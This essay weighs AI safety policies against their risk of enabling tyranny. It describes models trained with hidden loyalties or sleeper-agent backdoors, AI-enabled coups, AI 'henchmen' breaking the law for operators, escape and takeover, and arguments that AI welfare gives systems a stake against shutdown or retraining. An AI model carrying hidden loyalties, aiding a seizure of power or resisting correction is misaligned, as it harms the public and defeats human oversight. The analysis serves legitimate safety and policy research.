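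Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each commander has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten obey only about 11% of the time. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, they will probably make the same choice, so the chance is close to 80%. Real commanders watch one another, so human armies are less safe than this calculation suggests. But if the model had only a 1% chance of obeying such an order, its copies would be a better safeguard than the ten commanders.

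*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden, 2025) describes three routes to a coup. In the first, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. This might not look suspicious, because armies expect obedience. A government might buy AI drones to keep up with a rival and have them follow the normal chain of command, which ends with the head of state. Each purchase would reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needed. If he later cancelled an election, the drones would enforce his decision. He would not have to replace the whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups while other units did not intervene.

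The second route is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with enough access, could train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve its customers. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually use one of them. Some evidence suggests that developers could hide a behaviour this way. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. To help with a coup, a model would need a much more complicated hidden goal and would have to recognise the right moment to act.

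The third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few insiders could have the equivalent of thousands of experts working on strategy, weapons and hacking, while everyone else had weaker advisers. Developers also keep research versions of their models that refuse far fewer requests than the public versions. Exclusive access would make the second route easier, because an executive could use AI systems to insert a hidden loyalty instead of relying on human engineers, who might report it.

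The three researchers want developers and governments to forbid the use of AI for coups, including by their own staff. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems. But Hadshar warned in the interview with Qureshi that such audits could lower the risk of a coup by one group and raise the risk of a coup by another. A president who feared that his AI soldiers secretly served their manufacturer might keep human soldiers. An audit that removed this fear would prevent a coup by the manufacturer but make it easier for the president to stage one.

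### Would uncontrollable AI stop a tyrant?

Some people conclude that progress in alignment is dangerous, and that researchers should perhaps keep their methods secret. Others usually reply that an AI system nobody can control doesn't protect people from tyranny. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd often does so because he cares about the people in it. A misaligned AI system might refuse because the order interfered with its own goals, but it might just as easily fire, or obey a dictator for as long as this brought it more power.

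A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup by people would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it.

This reply is mostly right. Unreliable AI does offer some protection, since a careful plotter would not replace his army with machines that might turn on him. But a reckless one might, and the protection would disappear once anyone learned to control the machines. Whether better alignment reduces total risk depends on the size of each effect. Suppose it halves the chance of losing control but adds three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. It then reduces total risk if the original chance of losing control was above 6%.

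Developers can build a system that people can correct and switch off but that still refuses some orders. How much the system's obedience adds to the risk of dictatorship depends on which orders it refuses.

### Whom should an AI obey?

An AI system could obey its operator (the person or organisation that gives it instructions), obey the law even when its operator tells it not to, or act on its own values.

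| | Its operator | The law | Its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response to an order to arrest opposition leaders** | Carries it out | Refuses if the arrests are illegal | Refuses if it thinks the arrests are wrong |
| **Who can change its behaviour** | The operator | Legislators and judges | Its developer, if it does not resist |
| **Main danger** | A malicious operator | Bad laws, and disputes about what the law is | Mistaken values that nobody can correct |

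Obedience to the operator makes an AI system easy to correct but does nothing to prevent misuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that serve their operator loyally and break the law on the operator's behalf when they expect to get away with it. Unlike human officials, who have to worry about going to prison themselves, an AI henchman would be deterred only by the risk of getting its operator into trouble.

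One paper gives the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight. To punish him for being rude to a guard, a warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The AI is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note was real, and some states are immune from such claims.

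O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI systems that refuse to break the law for their operators. They are most confident about this for government work, where they would require proof that a system follows the law before officials could use it. They care most about the core of constitutional and criminal law and do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They also accept that a system may sometimes have to act when the law is unclear. Current models can read laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code.

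Law also has a better claim to authority than a company's idea of good behaviour. In a democracy, elected representatives make the law, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with Google's image generator in early 2024. Google had adjusted it to show more diverse people, and it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many users concluded that developers were imposing their politics.

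An AI system that follows the law will also follow bad laws. In Germany in 1933, it would have obeyed the laws made by Hitler's cabinet once parliament had given the cabinet power to legislate. Law-following AI is therefore a better defence against a sudden illegal coup than against a ruler who first takes control of the legislature and the courts.

Military AI could also struggle when people disagree about what is legal. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a similar emergency, so when President Yoon declared it in December 2024, soldiers had to judge within hours whether his order was valid. Kokotajlo and colleagues have suggested that military AI could stay out of an unclear constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This would work only if enough human soldiers remained.

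*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) presents the legal side of the proposal to make AI systems follow the law as easier than the technical side. Spanish law, for example, already has entities that can bear duties without being full legal persons. The harder problem is that a system might follow the law during tests and break it later. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects their ideas without claiming a consensus.

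A government could avoid the problem by keeping AI out of sensitive jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a broad ban because AI could improve public services, officials may need AI to oversee other AI, and foreign rivals might use it anyway. A narrower rule would have fewer of these drawbacks. For instance, a country could automate its tax office and supply depots but keep people in the units that guard its parliament.

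Only an AI system with values of its own would refuse an order that was legal but monstrous. But if it also resisted correction, a mistake in those values could become permanent. The system would then be misaligned, even if it believed it was protecting people.

### What the developers have chosen

The leading companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these combine the three answers. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should generally put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical values. Like a conscientious objector, it may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist by lying, sabotaging its work or trying to escape. It must also never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks it to. The document compares Claude to a soldier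 who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. The model must not break the law or help with mass surveillance, but it also should not enforce law or morality on its own initiative, for example by reporting users to the authorities.

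Both companies therefore want models that may refuse but will not resist. This is a sensible compromise, because a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than mistaken resistance, and people can retrain a model that refuses too often. It works less well if a country depends on AI for its power grid or its defence, since a refusal in those systems could be dangerous.

AI systems that refuse illegal orders will also refuse some legal ones by mistake. Suppose an army gives its AI systems 100,000 orders, of which 100 are illegal. If the systems refuse 95% of the illegal orders and 1% of the legal ones, they will block 95 illegal orders and 999 legal ones. Commanders would not tolerate this for long. If the systems refused only in grave and obvious cases, such as an order to attack parliament, they would make far fewer mistakes and still block the orders that matter most in a coup.

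Published rules do not cover every model. Anthropic says its constitution applies to its general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised models. Government customers can also press for looser limits. In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

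Each side had a reasonable concern. An unelected company should not decide how a democracy defends itself, but existing law may allow kinds of surveillance that were impractical before AI. A law limiting military AI would address both concerns better than a contract, because it would bind every supplier and a president could not cancel it alone.

### If AI systems can be harmed

Making AI systems obedient could also harm the systems themselves, if they have interests that matter morally. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined this possibility in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). Developers confine AI systems, place them in fake situations to see what they do, inspect their internal workings, retrain them to change their goals and shut them down. If developers treated people this way, we would call it imprisonment, deception, surveillance, forced alteration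 of the mind and killing. Long, Sebo and Sims also consider suffering and the denial of legal and political rights. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong.

Nobody knows whether any AI system can be harmed. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% by 2050. Many people who give such estimates study the subject, and they may take the possibility more seriously than other experts do. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned from people's descriptions of theirs and developers can train it to claim or deny having any.

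In *AI Welfare Risks*, Adrià Moret argues that restricting AI systems' behaviour or training them with reinforcement learning could harm them in the near future. Advanced systems may have desires, and on some theories of welfare, frustrating a being's desires is bad for it even if it feels nothing.

The number of AI systems makes the question harder to ignore. If a million copies of a model are running and there is a 5% chance that they can suffer, the expected number that can suffer is 50,000. But the copies are alike, so the real number is probably either zero or a million. It is also unclear what would harm them. For example, shutting down a model whose weights are saved might be more like sleep than death.

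Developers can still take simple precautions in case models have feelings. Anthropic has let some of its models end abusive conversations since August 2025, and has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Developers lose little by these measures if the models feel nothing, and neither stops people from correcting or switching off a model.

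*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that AI safety and AI welfare often call for the same work, though it accepts that some real conflicts remain. Researchers who understood what a system wanted could better predict when it was dangerous and when it was suffering. A system that wanted to do its work would have less reason to rebel and would suffer less frustration. People might also make deals with a system whose goals differed from theirs, which would give it an alternative to escaping.

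Long discussed a world of very successful alignment in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but stressed that he did not expect it to come about. Even successful alignment might not settle whether it is moral to make AI systems obedient. Some philosophers think it is wrong to create a being with human-like interests and design it to be a contented servant, while others see no harm if it truly enjoys the work.

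AI welfare and AI safety conflict most sharply over shutdown. If an AI system had a right to continue running, people could not freely switch it off when it became dangerous. Giving up human control might not help AI systems either. Carl Shulman, in an interview quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, argues that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. An AI system that took over could create other AI systems for its own purposes, and might not care how it treated them.

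Some American states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI, according to MINT Lab. Legislators could repeal such a ban if better evidence of AI welfare appeared, but it would be much harder to take rights back from millions of capable AI systems that wanted to keep them.

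## Weighing AI safety policies against the harms they may cause

AI safety policies have side effects, and the worst of them may be as hard to undo as an AI catastrophe. The table compares four policies, ranging from laws that only require developers to disclose their safety practices to a single project that builds all the most advanced AI.

| | Disclosure laws | Licensing of frontier models | International chip controls with a pause | Single central project |
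|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target risk reduced** | A little, if outsiders catch faults that a developer missed | More, if tests can detect dangerous models | Potentially a lot, for a few years | Uncertain: less racing at home, perhaps more abroad |
| **Main countervailing risk** | Rivals use published details to go faster | Officials favour large companies or punish critics | War over enforcement, or surveillance that keeps growing | Lasting rule by whoever controls the project |
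| **Type** | Offset | Transformation | Substitution | Substitution |
| **Who bears it** | Everyone | Small developers, their customers and the government's critics | Everyone, but most of all people in the rival states | Everyone outside the ruling group |
| **Reversibility** | Legislators can repeal the law, but nobody can recall what companies published | Good while courts and elections work | Good for the pause, none for a major war | Possibly none |
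| **Evidence for the countervailing risk** | Weak | Fairly good on competition, thinner on political abuse | Some on chip markets, mostly argument on war | Historical analogy and argument |

A misalignment catastrophe would harm everyone, so no side effect of a safety policy can fall only on people whom the catastrophe would have spared. A side effect therefore counts as a transformation here if it falls mainly on a few groups, as the burden of licensing does. The pause has a second side effect of this type, since the people who died waiting for new medicines would mostly be old or sick.

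The evidence is best for the mildest harms. Economists can measure whether a licence makes a market more concentrated, but nobody can test whether a single AI project would lead to dictatorship. An analyst who counted only well-documented side effects would judge licensing most harshly and the single project least harshly, when that ranking should probably be reversed.

The benefits are uncertain too. A single project would reduce the risk of misalignment only if its leaders used their freedom from competition to be careful. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A project run with those priorities might be no safer than the companies it replaced.

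*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, includes a November 2025 interview with the policy researcher Helen Toner. She says some people who fear misalignment want fewer AI developers because a smaller number would be easier to coordinate and regulate. But she thinks history gives little reason to expect a very small group to use such a powerful technology well.

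### A model with two disasters

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and that their views on policy depend on this number. A simple model shows how much. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the policy. The model treats this catastrophe as extinction.
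- *r* is the share of that chance that the policy removes.
- *t* is the chance of a lasting tyranny if people avoid the catastrophe.
- *q* is the amount the policy adds to *t*.
- *w* is how bad a lasting tyranny is compared with extinction, so a value of 1 makes them equally bad.

The expected loss, as a share of the loss from certain extinction, is then:

Without the policy: p + (1 − p)tw

With the policy: p(1 − r) + (1 − p(1 − r))(t + q)w

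In each line, the first term is the loss from AI catastrophe. The second is the chance of avoiding that catastrophe, times the chance that tyranny follows, times how bad tyranny is.

Suppose that the policy removes a fifth of the AI risk and raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 5% to 8%, and that tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. These inputs and those in the variations below are invented.

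If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, the policy cuts the expected loss from 52.5% to 44.8%. It prevents extinction in 10% of cases, but 8% of those cases still end in tyranny, so this lowers the expected loss by 9.2 points. The policy also raises the risk of tyranny by 3 points in the half of cases where people would have avoided extinction anyway, which adds 1.5 points to the expected loss. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, the policy raises the expected loss from 5.1% to 8.1%, because there is almost no AI risk to remove.

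The verdict flips at the value of *p* for which:

p / (1 − p) = wq / (r(1 − w(t + q)))

The policy reduces the expected loss only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is above a threshold, which is about 14% with the inputs above. The next table shows how the threshold changes with *q* and *w*.

| Added risk of tyranny (*q*) | Tyranny a tenth as bad as extinction | Half as bad | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
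|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| 3 points | 1.5% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 26.3% |
| 10 points | 4.8% | 21.3% | 37.0% | 58.8% |

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and considers tyranny equally bad should oppose a policy if it adds 3 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, but support it if it adds 1 point. Better safeguards against abuse could therefore settle some disagreements without changing anyone's estimate of the AI risk. They would be unlikely to persuade someone who puts the AI risk at 0.1%, for whom the policy is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.02 points. For someone who puts the AI risk at 50%, the policy could add almost 16 points and still be worthwhile.

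The same model can rank the four policies. The values of *r* and *q* in this table are guesses meant only to show the method, with *t* still at 5% and *w* at 1. The figure for disclosure laws is net of any help they give to rivals.

| Policy | AI risk removed (*r*) | Added risk of tyranny (*q*) | Better than nothing if *p* is above | Best of the four if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | 5% | 0 | 0% | Below 5% |
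| Licensing | 15% | 0.5 points | 3.4% | 5% to 10% |
| Chip controls with a pause | 40% | 3 points | 7.5% | Above 10% |
| Single project | 20% | 8 points | 31% | Never |

If the AI risk is 9%, chip controls with a pause do more good than harm, but licensing does better. The single project comes out badly because the guesses reflect Davidson and Hadshar's doubt that it would reduce misalignment risk very much. If it removed half of that risk, it would be the best of the four whenever *p* was above about 43%. Governments can also combine policies, and a licensing agency would need most of the information that disclosure laws produce.

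People who are unsure about *p* can use a probability-weighted average. Someone torn between Wiblin's two extremes should support the original example policy if they give the 50% view at least a 28% chance of being right. The high estimate largely determines the average because it is so much larger. The same arithmetic applies to the risk of tyranny. If there is a one in three chance that a policy adds 10 percentage points to that risk and otherwise adds nothing, the analyst should use 3.3 points, even though the most likely figure is zero.

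The model leaves out financial costs, war and delay. At a 50% AI risk, the example policy's gain of 7.7 points would offset about ten years of delay, at the break-even rate for people alive today. The model also treats *p* and *t* as unrelated, although AI able to overthrow governments by itself could help a dictator do so. Some policies might lower both risks, which would make *q* negative.

In *Quotes*, the compiler doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether a policy is good on average without making an arbitrary choice. This is a serious objection to chip controls and the single project, whose effects could plausibly be very large in either direction. It is a weaker objection to disclosure laws, because they add almost no risk of tyranny, whatever one believes about AI.

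### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as "authoritarian lock-in."

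The list had no item called loss of control. The closest items were misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-replication but also cover misuse by people.

| Average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |

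Putting these figures straight into the model would be a mistake. An AI failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, but it would be far less severe than extinction. The definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than tyranny. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may not treat different harms equally, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

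The experts may also have overestimated the risks. Some volunteered for the study, and people who worry about a subject are more likely to volunteer. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. If the example policy removes a fifth of the AI risk, the expert should accept at most 0.6 percentage points of added tyranny risk and the superforecaster at most 0.076.

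The study does support the more modest conclusion that people who work on AI risks think power centralisation is roughly as serious as misalignment. A policymaker who considers only one of them is therefore ignoring much of the field. Power centralisation was also one of only five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. But the ranking of the two risks means little, because about 80 experts were eligible to rate power centralisation and the 95% range for its business-as-usual estimate runs from 12% to 25%.

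The fall in both estimates suggests that society can reduce both dangers at once, but it can't show that any single policy would do so, because the researchers left the mitigations almost undefined. An expert might have imagined safety tests when rating misalignment and competition law when rating power centralisation. The researchers also did not ask about the mitigations' side effects, which must be known to estimate *q*.

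### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

Choosing *w* is a moral judgement, and knowledge of AI doesn't help much with it. One way is to give extinction a value of 0 and a free future a value of 1. If a future under tyranny is worth 0.3, then *w* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If that future would be worse than extinction, its value is negative and *w* is above 1.

People who put *w* below 1 can point out that citizens of the Soviet Union and North Korea have fallen in love, raised children and mostly wanted to go on living. Survivors can also hope that the regime will fall, as most totalitarian regimes have. But the overview *Stable totalitarianism* describes a lasting totalitarian regime as a fate as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would have very little hope of escape.

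The chance that a regime will fall should count only once. If *t* already excludes regimes that would collapse within a few decades, the chance of collapse shouldn't also lower *w*.

On the other side, thedavidsj thinks a permanently authoritarian future could plausibly be worse than no future at all, because it could contain vast suffering and a great loss of liberty. This is more plausible if creating miserable people is bad but failing to create happy people is no loss. On that view, the loss from extinction would be the lives of the 8 billion people alive today, whereas a cruel regime could have new victims in every generation for thousands of years. Someone who thinks the loss of all future happy lives would be a tragedy will choose a much lower *w*.

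If the chance of lasting tyranny is 5% and *w* is above 20, human survival is on average worse than extinction even before anyone adopts a policy. Few people believe this, and those who don't should accept a lower value for *w* or *t*.

Tyrannies also differ in how bad they are. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from Forethought, argues against treating every future as either a complete success or a complete failure, partly because different groups might end up with different shares of the world's resources. A regime that banned opposition parties but otherwise left people alone might have a *w* of 0.2, while one that tortured people on a large scale might have a *w* of 2. If three-quarters of lasting tyrannies were like the first and the rest like the second, the average *w* would be 0.65.

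The difference between intrusive government and tyranny matters for the same reason. Huemer (2020), a philosopher known for his distrust of government, finds one argument against liberty hard to answer. The argument is that human survival is so valuable, given how many people could live in the future, that protecting it may justify a fairly intrusive state. He says this does not justify concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government. A state that inspects data centres while voters can still remove its leaders has a *w* near zero. The larger worry is that its powers would make tyranny easier to establish, and that risk should be counted in *q*.

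*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as dampening enthusiasm for political liberty and technological progress, since even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a technology's large expected benefits. But a small chance that a safety measure leads to permanent tyranny can likewise outweigh the measure's expected benefits.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism, on either factual or moral grounds. He thinks people discussing AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint might help authoritarian states, perhaps partly because they fear encouraging a race with China. He does not give a value for *w*, but his view implies that it should not be zero.

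### Choices that nobody can undo

One common argument for acting early is that people can repeal a bad law but can't recover from extinction. This is a good argument for disclosure laws and probably for most forms of licensing. It fails for a policy that might create a permanent tyranny, because nobody could repeal that policy either, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle which disaster to risk.

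Irreversibility makes it more valuable to keep options open. Carlsmith wants governments to prepare now to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that they need to. In his view, critics who reject restraint even though they accept that humanity might survive some scenarios only through it are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He also warns supporters of restraint that the downsides of the available forms could outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

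Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%, and better evidence will eventually show which. Adopting the original example policy now reduces the expected loss by an average of about 2.4 points. Waiting for the evidence, and adopting the policy only if the risk proves to be high, reduces it by about 3.9 points if the evidence arrives in time and by nothing if it comes too late. Waiting is therefore better only if the evidence has at least a 61% chance of arriving in time.

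The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that managing a loss of control could take a lot of preparation, even though its likelihood is uncertain. A government that waited until the danger was clear to start training inspectors might not have them ready for years. This favours preparing early, even if one doesn't expect to act until later.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, objected in an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes* that giving a government an additional option is not neutral, because you don't know who will be in power when someone uses it. In the example above, waiting has no advantage if the unused powers add as much to the risk of tyranny as the policy itself would, so creating the powers in advance is worthwhile only if they are harder to abuse while unused.

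Some preparations meet this condition better than others. A government could train inspectors, agree on tests and count chips without giving any official the power to stop a training run, and the legislature could vote to grant that power later. A remote off switch in every chip would be much more dangerous to keep in reserve, since whoever took over the government could use it at once.

### The same standard of evidence for both risks

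From 2001 to 2006, John Graham, Wiener's co-author, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, he told senior officials that new guidelines would apply to major proposed rules from January 2004. The guidelines asked agencies to apply the same standards of information and analysis to a rule's side effects as to its direct effects.

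Richard Revesz, who had criticised risk tradeoff analysis as one-sided, held the same job in 2023. His office proposed to stop using the terms "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks", arguing that the difference between direct and indirect effects does not matter to the analysis. The free-market group CEI objected that the two kinds of effect differ fundamentally and that the proposal changed more than wording. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the older guidelines restored. Legislators may have good reasons to limit the aims an agency can pursue, but a death from a side effect is still a death, so an estimate of total harm should count both kinds of effect.

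It is harder to hold both risks to the same standard when neither has a historical record. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape control. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for six properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, to be "weakly plausible." The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of its own circumstances.

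These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not probability. The studies covered systems only up to mid-2025, before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the models involved in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing loss-of-control risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

The evidence on tyranny has similar gaps. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found that AI systems in democracies also have features that enable authoritarian control, and gives the example of a privately run network of cameras that read car number plates. This suggests that the tools of repression can spread without a dictator or very advanced AI. It provides little evidence about whether a repressive government would last forever, or whether an AI safety law would make one more likely, so it bears on *t* more than on *q*.

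Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators should not demand equal evidence for every kind of risk. Nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to see whether it takes over, so the best possible evidence for that risk will always be weaker than the evidence for an ordinary fault. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause, but the argument is sound. It applies equally to the risk that a licensing agency could enable tyranny, which nobody can responsibly test either.

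A fair standard is to judge each risk by the evidence we should expect to find if it were real. If strong AI systems tend to deceive their developers, weaker ones should sometimes do so in tests, and they have. If governments tend to misuse licensing powers, there should be past cases, and Nixon's threat to the Washington Post's television licences is one. For both risks, there is much stronger evidence for the early steps towards disaster than for the last step.

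In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate AI catastrophe into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that each step towards any of them needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that it could kill everyone, and showing that people have delegated a great deal of authority does not show that they could never take it back.

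Suppose an analyst breaks both risks into steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | AI catastrophe | Tyranny caused by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Developers train a system with dangerous goals: 50% | A leader tries to misuse the agency: 20% |
| **Second** | They fail to notice in time: 40% | Courts and voters fail to stop it: 30% |
| **Third** | Nobody can stop the system: 30% | The regime lasts indefinitely: 10% |
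| **Result** | 6% | 0.6% |

A policy that removes a fifth of the AI risk is then worthwhile, because it would do more harm than good only if it added more than 1.2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. An opponent who doubled the last two figures for tyranny as a precaution would get 2.4 points and reject the policy. If the opponent also doubled the last two figures for AI, the estimated risk of catastrophe would rise to 24% and the policy would be worthwhile again.
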